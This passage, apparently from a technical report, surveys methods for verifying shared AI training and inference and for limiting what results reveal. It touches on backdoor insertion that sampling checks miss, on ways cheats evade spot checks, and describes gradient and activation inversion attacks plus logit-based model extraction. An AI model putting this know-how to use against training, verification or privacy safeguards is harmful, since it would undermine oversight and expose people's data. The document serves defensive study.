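Participants can also lie about their data. In the earlier example of federated averaging, two hospitals with 300 and 100 scans arrived at an average weight of 2.4. If the smaller hospital claimed to have 900 scans, the average would fall to 2.0.

A proof that someone computed a step correctly does not show that the inputs were accurate. If a hospital mislabels its scans, its update will harm the model even if it computes every training step correctly. The other parties can test each update on their own examples and reject those that make the model worse, but these tests would miss a backdoor triggered only by a rare phrase. They can at least require everyone to commit to their data, weights and settings in advance, so that nobody can swap them later.

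The methods below are mainly for parties that compute on ordinary machines, because malicious-secure MPC has its own checks and an enclave's attestation is evidence that the agreed program ran.

### Commitments and hash trees

The simplest kind of commitment is a hash of the data together with a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could discover a short secret, such as a score between 0 and 1,000, by hashing every possible value. To open the commitment, its owner reveals the data and the random number, and the other parties check that these give the same hash.

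A training run produces too much data to open all at once. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the trainer commit to everything with one number, called the root, and later open any single item. Suppose a trainer has four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) with the hashes 12, 45, 7 and 30. The toy rule used earlier for an enclave's measurement multiplies the left number by 31, adds the right one and keeps the last three digits. It turns 12 and 45 into 417, 7 and 30 into 247, and then 417 and 247 into 174, which the trainer publishes as the root.

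To prove that the third hash is 7, the trainer reveals only 30 and 417. The checker combines 7 with 30 to get 247, then 417 with 247 to get 174, which matches the root. If the trainer had changed the 7 to an 8, the result would be 205. With real 32-byte hashes, proving one item out of a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

### Rerunning random steps

The most direct check is to repeat some of the work.

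1. The trainer saves a checkpoint after every step, builds a hash tree over the checkpoints and data batches, and publishes the root.
2. The checker then picks some steps at random.
3. For each of these steps, the trainer hands over the checkpoint from before the step and the batch of data, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The checker reruns the step and compares the hash of the result with the one in the tree.

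The trainer has to publish the root before it learns which steps the checker will pick, or it could do just those steps properly. If a share p of the steps is false, n random checks catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the steps are false (p = 1%) and the checker checks 300 of them (n = 300), the chance of catching at least one false step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. A 95% chance takes about 3/p checks, which means 3,000 checks if one step in a thousand is false and three million if one in a million is. The length of the run hardly matters, so the checker learns as much from 300 checks on a run of ten million steps as on a run of 100,000.

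Random checks work well against laziness, because a participant that wants to save 1% of its costs has to skip about 1% of its steps. But poisoning may take only one step, in which the trainer swaps in weights that contain a backdoor. In a run of 100,000 steps, 300 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding that step. In an older approach, the checker reruns the stretches in which the weights changed most, but Arun and colleagues cite practical attacks on it.

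### Refereed disputes

The customer can also pay two companies to each do the whole job independently, and accept the results if they match. Otherwise, a referee has to find out who is wrong without repeating the job. Verde, a system from Arun and colleagues at the company Gensyn, does this by searching for the first point where the two runs differ.

Suppose a hospital has hired two cloud companies to run the same 8,000 training steps, and they return different models.

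1. Each company sends the referee the hashes of 20 checkpoints, 400 steps apart. The hashes agree at step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800.
2. Both companies rerun those 400 steps and save a checkpoint every 20 steps. They agree at step 2,600 and differ at step 2,620.
3. They rerun those 20 steps and save every checkpoint. They agree after step 2,612 and differ after step 2,613.
4. For step 2,613, each company sends a hash for every operation, such as a matrix product. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
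5. The referee asks for the inputs to that operation, computes it, and rejects the company whose output is wrong.

Verde's search takes fewer than the 13 rounds that repeated halving would need here, because each company sends many hashes at a time. The reruns add 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. For a model with eight billion weights, 20 checkpoints take up about 640 GB at four bytes per weight.

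Sometimes the last step needs no computation. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee can look it up in the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, the referee can ask each of them to open it from an earlier commitment. When the referee has to compute something, it needs about a hundredth of the resources that the whole model would require.

The referee will always accept the correct result if at least one company is honest. If both make the same false claim, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. Arun and colleagues warn that two companies could share a fault simply because they use the same data centre. The method also at least doubles the cost, since two companies do the same work.

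### Why honest machines disagree

Rerunning a step works only if two honest machines get exactly the same result, and ordinary GPUs often don't. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

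A GPU splits each long sum among many small processors, and the split depends on the chip, the software and the number of inputs the GPU handles at once. Two models trained from the same starting point can therefore diverge even if nobody has cheated.

Gensyn's RepOps library solves this by always doing the arithmetic in the same order. To multiply two matrices, it computes many entries of the result in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in sequence, so different Nvidia GPUs produce identical results. On an A100, this made Llama models with one and eight billion weights 58% to 126% slower. On an older T4 GPU, training the smaller model took almost five times as long. RepOps supports only one GPU per machine and 32-bit arithmetic, whereas large models typically train on many GPUs with 16-bit or smaller numbers.

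Fixing the order slows training less if everyone uses the same hardware. For *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang trained a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100s, using settings that made every run identical. Training took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% longer with texts of 8,192. But if GPUs split individual layers between them, the settings that make combining their results repeatable reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

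A third approach is to record how the original machine did its calculations, so that a program can imitate their order on other hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, lists what the checker needs: the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the machines divided the work, and the number of inputs in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model is in use. Cankaya has demonstrated this approach for a model with four billion weights, but the program is still slow.

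Checkers can also tolerate small differences, but then they need the numbers themselves rather than hashes, because the slightest change produces a completely different hash. A malicious party can also exploit the tolerance. If the checker accepts errors of up to 0.001, the party can alter every number by that much, and perhaps choose the alterations so that together they change the answer.

### Who may rerun a secret step

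Anyone who reruns a step needs the weights and data used in it. In Verde, both companies have the model's design, all its weights and the training data, and the referee has the design, the starting weights and the training data. This suits a customer who rents computing power for a job with no secrets, but it doesn't suit most joint computations, which are meant to keep each party's weights or data private.

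How much a rerun exposes depends on how the parties divided the work. If each lab trains its own copy of a filter, lab A already has the weights but would need lab B's flagged requests to check B's work. If the labs divide the model by layers, a checker needs one stage's weights and input activations. The regulator cannot check the work of labs A and B, because line five of their specification does not allow it to see either lab's collection of flagged requests.

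The labs could let an enclave do the rerun, but they would again have to decide whose hardware to trust. Alternatively, the party that did the work could prove that it did so correctly.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof for a neural network mainly has to show that long sums of products have the claimed totals. The sumcheck protocol does this without making the checker compute those sums.

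Suppose a prover has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. It arranges them in a table with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), numbers the rows and columns 0 and 1, and extends the table linearly to rows and columns with other numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The rows add up to 8 and 9. The prover sends the line through these two values, which is 8 + x for row x. The checker confirms that 8 + 9 = 17.
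2. The checker picks a random row number, say 10. The line gives 18, so row 10 of the extended table should add up to 18.
3. Row 10 contains 3 − 10 = −7 and 5 + 20 = 25. The prover sends the line through these, −7 + 32y for column y. The checker confirms that −7 + 25 = 18.
4. The checker picks a random column, say 4. The line gives 121, which wraps around to 20. The prover opens its commitment at row 10, column 4, and the checker confirms that the value there is 20.

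A prover who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value for the random row. The prover would then have to send another false line in step 3, and the check against the commitment in step 4 would expose it. Cheating succeeds at most about 2% of the time in this small example, and real systems use much larger numbers, which make success far less likely. A sum with a billion terms needs about 30 rounds.

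The prover handles functions such as softmax by showing that each input-output pair appears in a public table. From the lines in the example, the checker also learns that the rows of secret numbers add up to 8 and 9. A proof is zero-knowledge only if the prover hides such values, for instance with random masks.

### What proofs cost

Proofs are slow mainly because the prover has to account for every intermediate number, using whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for. In February 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation took at least ten thousand times as much work as running it, though that figure has since fallen considerably.

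*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), released in November, proves that a complete reply from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, was computed correctly. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. An auditor could check 300 such replies for about $19, which would give a 95% chance of detecting a provider that cheats on 1% of its replies.

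Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. By default, FlashProve proves only the token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens. A looser option covers every token of a reply.

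Proofs of training are less developed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that a step of LoRA fine-tuning used the specified data and updated the adapter correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, although Xia and colleagues list its model size as unreported. Its method can merge the proofs of a whole run into one 4.1 MB file, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

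*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well the finished model does on inputs that an auditor chooses, rather than proving the training steps, so the work of proving doesn't grow with the length of the training run. The proof shows that the model reached the claimed quality, but not how it was trained.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | 803 s, one A100 | yes |
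| Sable (2026) | a complete reply | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 | no |
| FlashProve (2026) | the token after a 1,024-token text | 401 billion, 16 billion in use | about 9 s per text in batches of 24, one H100 | yes |
| *VeriLoRA* | one LoRA training step | 13 billion | about 250 s, one A100 | yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | performance on 512 chosen tokens | 13 billion | 131 s, one A100 | yes |

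VeriLoRA takes 122 seconds to prove each training step for a model with 3 billion weights. If labs A and B trained their filter as an adapter for a public model of that size, proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take about 10 hours on one GPU. Proving every step of a 1,000-step run would take 34 hours and would also catch a single false step.

Most of these proofs apply to a whole-number version of the model, so a provider has to run that version for its customers too. This affects the model's answers, and Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the ordinary model in 86.3% of cases. On two newer models, Solberg measured a drop of at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

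### Cheaper checks that cover less

A prover can also commit to all its activations and reveal only a few of them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the prover shows the checker the weights and activations along a path through the network. Committing to everything takes 5.8 milliseconds for a Llama model with seven billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

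*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a commitment that keeps the grid-like structure of the activations, which makes it faster to compute and open. After the prover has committed, the checker selects some layers, asks for the inputs to a few of their entries, and recomputes those entries. For LLaMA2-13B, this adds 98.6 milliseconds (0.97%) to an answer that takes 10.2 seconds. The checker's work takes 12 milliseconds (0.12%) and needs no GPU.

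This check caught 96% of the attacks in the main test and 90% of cases in which a provider had secretly rounded the weights to 4 bits. It does not prove that the whole answer is correct, because it misses errors within its tolerance and errors in layers that the checker doesn't select.

If the checker always picks the layers that affect the output most, a cheat who knows this can avoid them every time, but only 4% of attacks both escape detection and change the output. If the checker picks layers at random, 20% of attacks escape detection, and 11% both escape and change the output. Baser and colleagues recommend mixing the two methods.

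The checker also needs the model's weights to recompute the entries. The method's efficiency is therefore useful to a hospital that rents machines to run a public model, but a lab could not use the method to prove anything about a secret one. The method also depends on a one-time setup that uses secret numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge openings.

### A proposal for frontier pre-training

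None of these systems can prove that the full training of a large model was done correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued in June 2026 that such a proof is feasible if the auditor checks samples. Their design combines three kinds of evidence.

1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its data, its initial weights and a specification of every operation in a training step.
2. During training, it publishes roots for six sets of activations in every layer at every step.
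3. A device on the network cables, which the auditor controls or can verify, hashes the messages between machines. Without this witness, the company could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never took place.

The auditor can then challenge any step. The company reruns it and proves, for a random sample of the numbers, that the specified operations lead from one committed value to the next. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed, rather than a whole-number version of it. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the numbers is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰.

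A proof of one step assumes that the values at its start are correct, so the auditor relies on other checks to connect it to the rest of the run. The design can similarly use random checks to detect hidden data. If a company secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its batches contain undeclared material, and seven random checks have a 99.2% chance (1 − 2⁻⁷) of finding some.

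Only a small part of this exists. The estimates below are for a model with 405 billion weights that costs $100 million to train.

| Part of the design | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | measured with 7 billion weights on 8 H100s | 1.6–8.2% slower |
| Repeatable communication between GPUs | measured in separate tests | works for some ways of dividing a model, slow for others |
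| Hashing activations during training | estimate based on a test program | 0.5–1.5% slower |
| Saving the weights of the last 100 steps | calculation | 81 TB |
| Proof of one complete step | estimate | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 |
| A realistic mix of challenges | estimate | $326,000 |
| Proof of a backward pass in ordinary GPU arithmetic | not yet achieved for a full language model | – |

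Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and think a working prototype would take about three years. They regard the last row as the greatest risk, because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres. A run shared between organisations would usually span several data centres.

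### Checks without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's working paper proposes a way for rival states to verify an AI agreement without trusting each other's chips. Each state brings its own computer, and a result is released only if the computers' outputs match.

1. A network tap copies all traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The servers' owner receives the same signal and recomputes the hashes, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
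2. The owner keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed evaluation environment in its own data centre.
4. The environment contains at least three small clusters of computers from separate suppliers. The owner trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the third. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
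5. A verdict leaves the environment only if the clusters agree, and both sides receive it.

Both sides have to trust only simple parts that they can inspect, such as splitters made from two fused glass fibres, which copy a light signal. Neither side has to trust the fast chips that rerun the model. A small, secure computer gives these chips the inputs but not the claimed answer, so they cannot produce a matching answer without running the model.

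Cankaya presents this as a draft and invites criticism, and nobody has built the whole system. The paper leaves open how to install and power the equipment securely, and how a verifier outside the building would communicate with it. A malicious cluster could leak one bit each time it deliberately disagreed with the others, so the two sides would need to agree on a limit for such faults. Monitoring training is harder than monitoring a model in use, because the traffic between training machines is much heavier. Taps also reveal nothing about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists.

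A check can fail even when nobody cheated, because hardware sometimes makes silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run of ten million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 such errors, and each looks just like a small deliberate change. The parties therefore need a procedure for investigating a mismatch before any penalty applies.

The full system would be excessive for two companies, but they could use only the evaluation environment. Labs A and B could each put a computer in a sealed room, and both computers could rerun a sample of the training steps. Lab B would then have to be sure that lab A's computer could not send out what it had read.

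### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it shows | Cost | What the checker sees | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reruns | the sampled steps are correct | one rerun per sample | weights and data for those steps | the checker keeps the secrets |
| Refereed dispute (Verde) | the final result is correct | at least double, plus 58–126% for RepOps on an A100 | the starting weights and training data | at least one of the companies is honest |
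| TensorCommitments | the sampled entries are roughly correct | 0.97% for the prover, 0.12% for the checker | all weights, some activations | an honest setup |
| Proof without zero knowledge (Sable) | the whole reply is exact | 41–50 times the computation | values that gradually reveal the weights | cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training step (*VeriLoRA*) | the step is correct for the committed data | about 1,000 times the computation | neither weights nor data | cryptography |
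| Pre-training proposal | the sampled steps follow the specification | 2–10% of training cost, estimated | hashes and proofs | cryptography and the network device |
| MIRI's architecture | the sampled traffic matches the declared work | target below 10% of the hardware's cost | hashes and an agreed verdict | one's own computer, guards and inspected cables |

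## Limiting what the results and messages reveal

Secure computation hides everything except the agreed output, but that output can reveal the inputs, as the average of two salaries did. Suppose labs A and B each train a copy of their filter and use a perfectly secure protocol to average their updates. If the average for one weight is 0.3 and lab A submitted 0.5, A can calculate that B submitted 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Lab A can do the same for every weight and obtain B's whole update while following the protocol.

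### Secure aggregation

An average over more participants reveals less about each one. Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of several updates without seeing any individual update. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 2 and 8 for some weight, and numbers wrap around at 101.

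| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | + 30 (with East), + 12 (with West) | 47 |
| East | 2 | − 30 (with North), + 45 (with West) | 17 |
| West | 8 | − 12 (with North), − 45 (with East) | 52 |

The three numbers add up to 116, which wraps around to 15, the correct total. If West's connection fails before it sends anything, its masks stay in the other two numbers, and the total comes to 64 instead of 7. In practical versions, each hospital therefore gives the others secret shares of its masks in advance, so that they can remove its masks if it drops out.

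The total still reveals a lot when there are few participants. North can subtract its own 5 and learn that East and West together submitted 10. If North and East collude, they can work out that West submitted 8. Changes in membership are also risky, because subtracting a total without West from a total with West gives West's contribution.

### Recovering sentences from an average

Even an average over several other participants can contain readable text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by an ordinary participant who follows the protocol. The researchers tested it on language models with 160 million to 6 billion weights.

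1. The attacker subtracts its own gradient from the shared average, which leaves the average of everyone else's.
2. It examines the gradient of the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. In many models, only the rows for tokens in the others' texts are non-zero, so the attacker gets a list of their words.
3. It builds candidate sentences from these words, one token at a time. It keeps the continuations that fit the gradient of the output layer and read like natural text.
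4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced, and accepts the candidate if the average contains that gradient at a consistent strength.
5. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences and searches what is left.

In one test on the smallest model, four other participants each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews, cut to 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and repeating the subtraction brought the total to 100. All 100 were exact, and the attack produced no false sentences. Earlier attacks recovered no complete sentence in any of the settings tested.

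The attack gets weaker as the average covers more text, and recovery falls towards zero when the number of tokens greatly exceeds the model's width. With texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the accepted sentences were wrong. The full attack works only on models with a less common arrangement of layers, though a reduced version recovers some text from ordinary models. Clipping the gradients, a common precaution that limits their size, made no difference. Adding random noise to the gradients stopped exact recovery at every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried, although a later attack might tolerate some noise.

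Two or three hospitals training a model together should therefore not release an average after every round. They can keep the averages inside an enclave or as secret shares and release only the finished model, or they can add noise to each average before anyone sees it.

### Activations

Participants who split a model by layers exchange activations, and input text is easier to recover from these than from averaged gradients. *What Does the Server See?*, a 2026 paper on split models, cites a proof that different texts almost always produce different activations. Someone who knows the first layers can therefore search for the text that produces the activations they received.

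*LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) measured how well this works on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, split after its sixth layer. The attacker had the public version of the first six layers and saw the activations for 32-token passages from Wikipedia. It recovered 94.2% of the tokens and 13.7% of the passages in full. When it also saw the gradients that the server returns during training, it recovered 97.4% of the tokens and 37.8% of the passages in full. The small gain in tokens greatly increases the number of full passages recovered because all 32 tokens must be correct. If errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.942³², or 15%, without the gradients and 0.974³², or 43%, with them.

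Formulaic text is even easier to recover. A simpler attack recovered 63% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages but every token in artificial clinical notes written from templates. Real notes vary more, but hospitals do use standard forms.

Some defences protect text less well than they appear to. Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each activation with a secret decoy. It cut the recovery of whole passages to 1.5% or less, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and 48% to 66% of the names, which would matter to a hospital.

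Chen and colleagues, whose split-model work is discussed above, propose a more elaborate blend called MixGuard. The data owner uses secret coefficients to mix the activations of each text with those of several decoys. The server processes the mixtures, and the data owner unmixes the results and corrects the distortion with a small extra model. The table compares MixGuard with DP-Forward, which adds noise to the activations, using Qwen3-1.7B on a task where guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The overlap score, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the original word sequence an attack on the activations reproduced.

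| Defence | Accuracy | Overlap with the original text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 0.758 |
| DP-Forward | 58.5% | 0.542 |
| MixGuard | 86.6% | 0.059 |

MixGuard's result is much better, but it is based on the attacks that Chen's team tried, including some adapted to the defence. MixGuard has no proof that rules out a stronger attack.

### Logits and answers

An outsider who collects many lists of a model's logits can work out the model's final weight matrix, which turns the last internal vector into logits, as well as the model's width. The independent directions in which the lists vary reveal this matrix, except for an unknown remixing of its inputs. In 2024, researchers used this method to recover the final layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer would cost less than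 $2,000.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that the major providers have since removed the queries this attack relied on, though an attacker may still be able to reconstruct full lists of logits by a slower search. Many services still show the 20 highest logits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that these can reveal features of the input that the question was not about. A hospital that shares logits but not the underlying records may therefore reveal more than it intends.

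Hiding the logits does little to stop someone from copying what a model can do. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, which raised its score on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer this private skill to a copy of the original model, keeping the kind of questions the same but varying the access to the trained model.

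| What the copier sees | Share of the private skill recovered |
|---|---|
| The highest logits | 12% |
| All logits | 56% |
| Written answers with their reasoning | 96% |

The written answers show each step of a solution, which is what the copy has to learn. The model in this test was small and the copy started from the same base, so the percentages may not hold for a large commercial model. The ranking still gives labs reason to doubt that plain answers are the safe option.

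A model's answers can also disclose private material it has been given to work with. Duddu and He ran models with seven to nine billion weights in an enclave and asked them questions designed to draw out protected details. The models disclosed them in 49% to 100% of answers. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist and had a second model check every answer and rewrite the ones that leaked, which cut the rate to between 0% and 4%. The check added 8.6 seconds to an answer that otherwise took two or three, and a rewrite added another 29.4 seconds. The model that judged indirect leaks was of the same type as the one that checked the answers, so both may have missed the same leaks.

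### Scores, timing and message sizes

A single score reveals little, but the difference between two scores can reveal a record. Suppose a detector finds 52 of 75 tumours, then 51 of 74 after one patient withdraws. Anyone who sees both results knows that this patient had a tumour and that the detector found it.

Encryption hides what a message contains but usually not how long it is or when it was sent. A language model writes one token at a time, so the time it takes shows roughly how long the answer is. If two banks ask a model in an enclave which kinds of fraud appear in both their files, a long wait suggests that they have many kinds in common. Duddu and He prevent this by having the model always generate the same number of tokens and discarding the padding, so an answer of 20 tokens takes as long as one of 200.

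The pattern in which a program reads its data can be just as revealing. In one of Duddu and He's tests, an observer who saw only which records a search had opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. This fell to 5% when the model read every record for every question. But that takes more work as the database grows, and they consider the method impractical beyond about 100,000 records.

### Capping how much can leave

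The simplest limit is on the volume of egress, the information allowed to leave the protected computation. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. If each evaluation may release at most 1 MB, releasing a full copy would take a million evaluations, or 274 years at ten a day. The limit holds however someone encodes the weights, as long as it covers every way out, including error messages. The controlled exit in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* serves this purpose.

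The calculation is reassuring only if nothing smaller than the full model is worth stealing. A thief who accepts a rough copy at two bits per weight needs only 250,000 evaluations. The half-megabyte adapter for sorting patients' messages would fit into the allowance for a single evaluation, as would 1,000 secret test questions of 64 tokens each (about 256 KB).

Copying a model's behaviour also takes far less data than copying its weights. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them, with translations, to train a Chinese model with 72 billion weights. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens at four bytes each, all 5,000 would total 40 MB, or 40 evaluations' worth.

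A cap on volume is weakest for personal records. One bit is enough to say whether a patient has HIV.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an output can reveal about any one record. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, given D′)

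The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the output does not depend on any one record. If ε is 0.5, seeing the output can change the odds of any guess about a patient's record by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the patient had a tumour could become at most 62% sure.

To achieve this for a count, the parties add random noise drawn from a Laplace distribution. Changing one record changes a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.5, the noise has an average size of 2 and stays within 6 in 95% of cases. If the detector found 52 of 75 tumours, the published count will probably lie between 46 and 58, which puts the detection rate between 61% and 77%. That may be precise enough for all the hospitals together. For West, where the detector found 10 of 25 tumours, the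 same noise gives a range from 16% to 64%, which is too wide to be much use.

The ε values of repeated releases add up. Four releases at ε = 0.5 add up to 2, which could raise the 50% guess to 88%. If the hospitals set 2 as their budget for these patients, they can publish four counts with this much noise and must then stop. To publish 20 counts, they would have to use ε = 0.1 for each, and the noise would have an average size of 10, which is too much for a total of 75.

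Training releases or uses an update at every step, so simply adding each step's ε would soon exhaust any budget. A thousand steps with ε = 0.01 each add up to 10. A more careful calculation gives a total of about 1.8, because the random privacy losses partly cancel out. For this, the parties must accept a small extra allowance δ (delta), here one in a million, which is added to the right-hand side of the definition. In each step, the trainer clips every record's gradient to a maximum length and then adds noise in proportion to that length. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, which fits what Shrikanth and colleagues found.

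The guarantee covers only the output that received the noise. When Chen's team applied this kind of training to the split model in the earlier table, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 61.0%, but the attack on the activations worked as well as before, with an overlap of 0.750, because the noise was in the gradients and the server could still read the activations. On an easier task, accuracy did not fall, so the parties have to measure how much accuracy they would lose on their own task.

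Differential privacy also doesn't hide patterns that many records share, because it protects each record individually. If most of lab B's flagged requests use the same trick, a good filter has to learn the trick, and lab A may be able to find it by testing the filter. A patient with ten scans gets weaker protection, with ten times the ε of a patient with one, unless the hospitals count all of a patient's scans as one record.

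### What a simulation proof covers

Cryptographers prove a different kind of limit, on what a protocol's messages reveal beyond its output. They imagine a program, called the simulator, that is given only the agreed output and the permitted leaks, such as the length of each input. If the simulator can produce fake messages that nobody can tell from the real ones, the real messages reveal nothing beyond what it was given.

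In the earlier multiplication of two secrets, the servers opened x − a = 4. A simulator that does not know x can imitate this message by drawing a random number between 0 and 255. Because a was random, the real value was equally likely to be any of these numbers, so the real and simulated values cannot be told apart, and the message reveals nothing about x.

The proof does not cover how much the output or the permitted leaks reveal, and it usually leaves out timing. Protocols with valid proofs let a data owner copy a company's adapter, because the results the data owner used counted as output. The list of permitted leaks is therefore the part of a security proof that lawyers and managers should read.

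### Distillation

No protection for weights prevents distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. A lab can keep its weights in a perfectly secure enclave and still lose much of their value through the answers it sells. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that labs use to turn their own large models into cheaper ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, a US security advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes billions of tokens taken from American models since late 2024, partly through resellers that hide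 who is using the models. It calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after that period.

China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called them unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

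Reuters reported in November that the two governments had already discussed the matter in July. According to a US official, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard method and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. The official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents and found that distillation is widespread in Chinese industry, but did not establish how much of the progress is due to it. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models.

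Detection is difficult because the queries look normal. Anthropic's figures come to an average of about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. *Caliber* (2026) says providers cannot reliably tell extraction from legitimate heavy use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) gives more reason for hope, because a signal that is weak in one query can build up over many.

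The US agencies recommend watching for unusual accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers to an evaluator would spoil a joint evaluation. But a lab knows its partners in a joint run and can count the answers each one gets, which is much harder with anonymous customers.

### Setting and tracking a leakage budget

The parties can use these limits together by agreeing on a leakage budget before the first run.

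1. List each secret and the smallest part of it that would be worth having, such as an adapter, one patient's diagnosis or a few thousand answers.
2. List everything that each party, and each coalition that might form, will see. Include intermediate values, error messages, message sizes and running times, as well as anything they can get elsewhere, for instance as customers.
3. Remove whatever the job does not need. The evaluator may need a label instead of logits, or a total instead of each hospital's count.
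4. Set a limit for each secret in a suitable unit: bytes for weights and test questions, ε for personal records, and number of answers for a model's behaviour. Fix the sizes and times of messages where they could reveal something.
5. Attack the planned set-up with the best current methods, using mock data. Politis and Pappas recommend running the same attack without the defence as well, because a defence can seem to work when the attack was too weak to succeed anyway.
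6. Have the protected software subtract each release from the budget before it sends anything, and refuse a release that would exceed the limit. Failed runs count too, if anyone sees a result or an error message.
7. Keep one account per secret across all runs. Parties that might collude share an account.

Suppose a lab lets an evaluator test its language model, partly on a hospital's records. The lab allows 10 MB and 3,000 answers in total, fewer than the 5,000 in the Shanghai project. Each answer has 200 tokens, or about 800 bytes. The hospital allows an ε of 2.

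| Release | Data | Answers | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 10 MB | 3,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 answers to safety questions | 0.8 MB | 1,000 | 0 |
| Number of errors on the hospital's records | a few bytes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both tests again after the lab updates the model | 0.8 MB | 1,000 | 0.5 |
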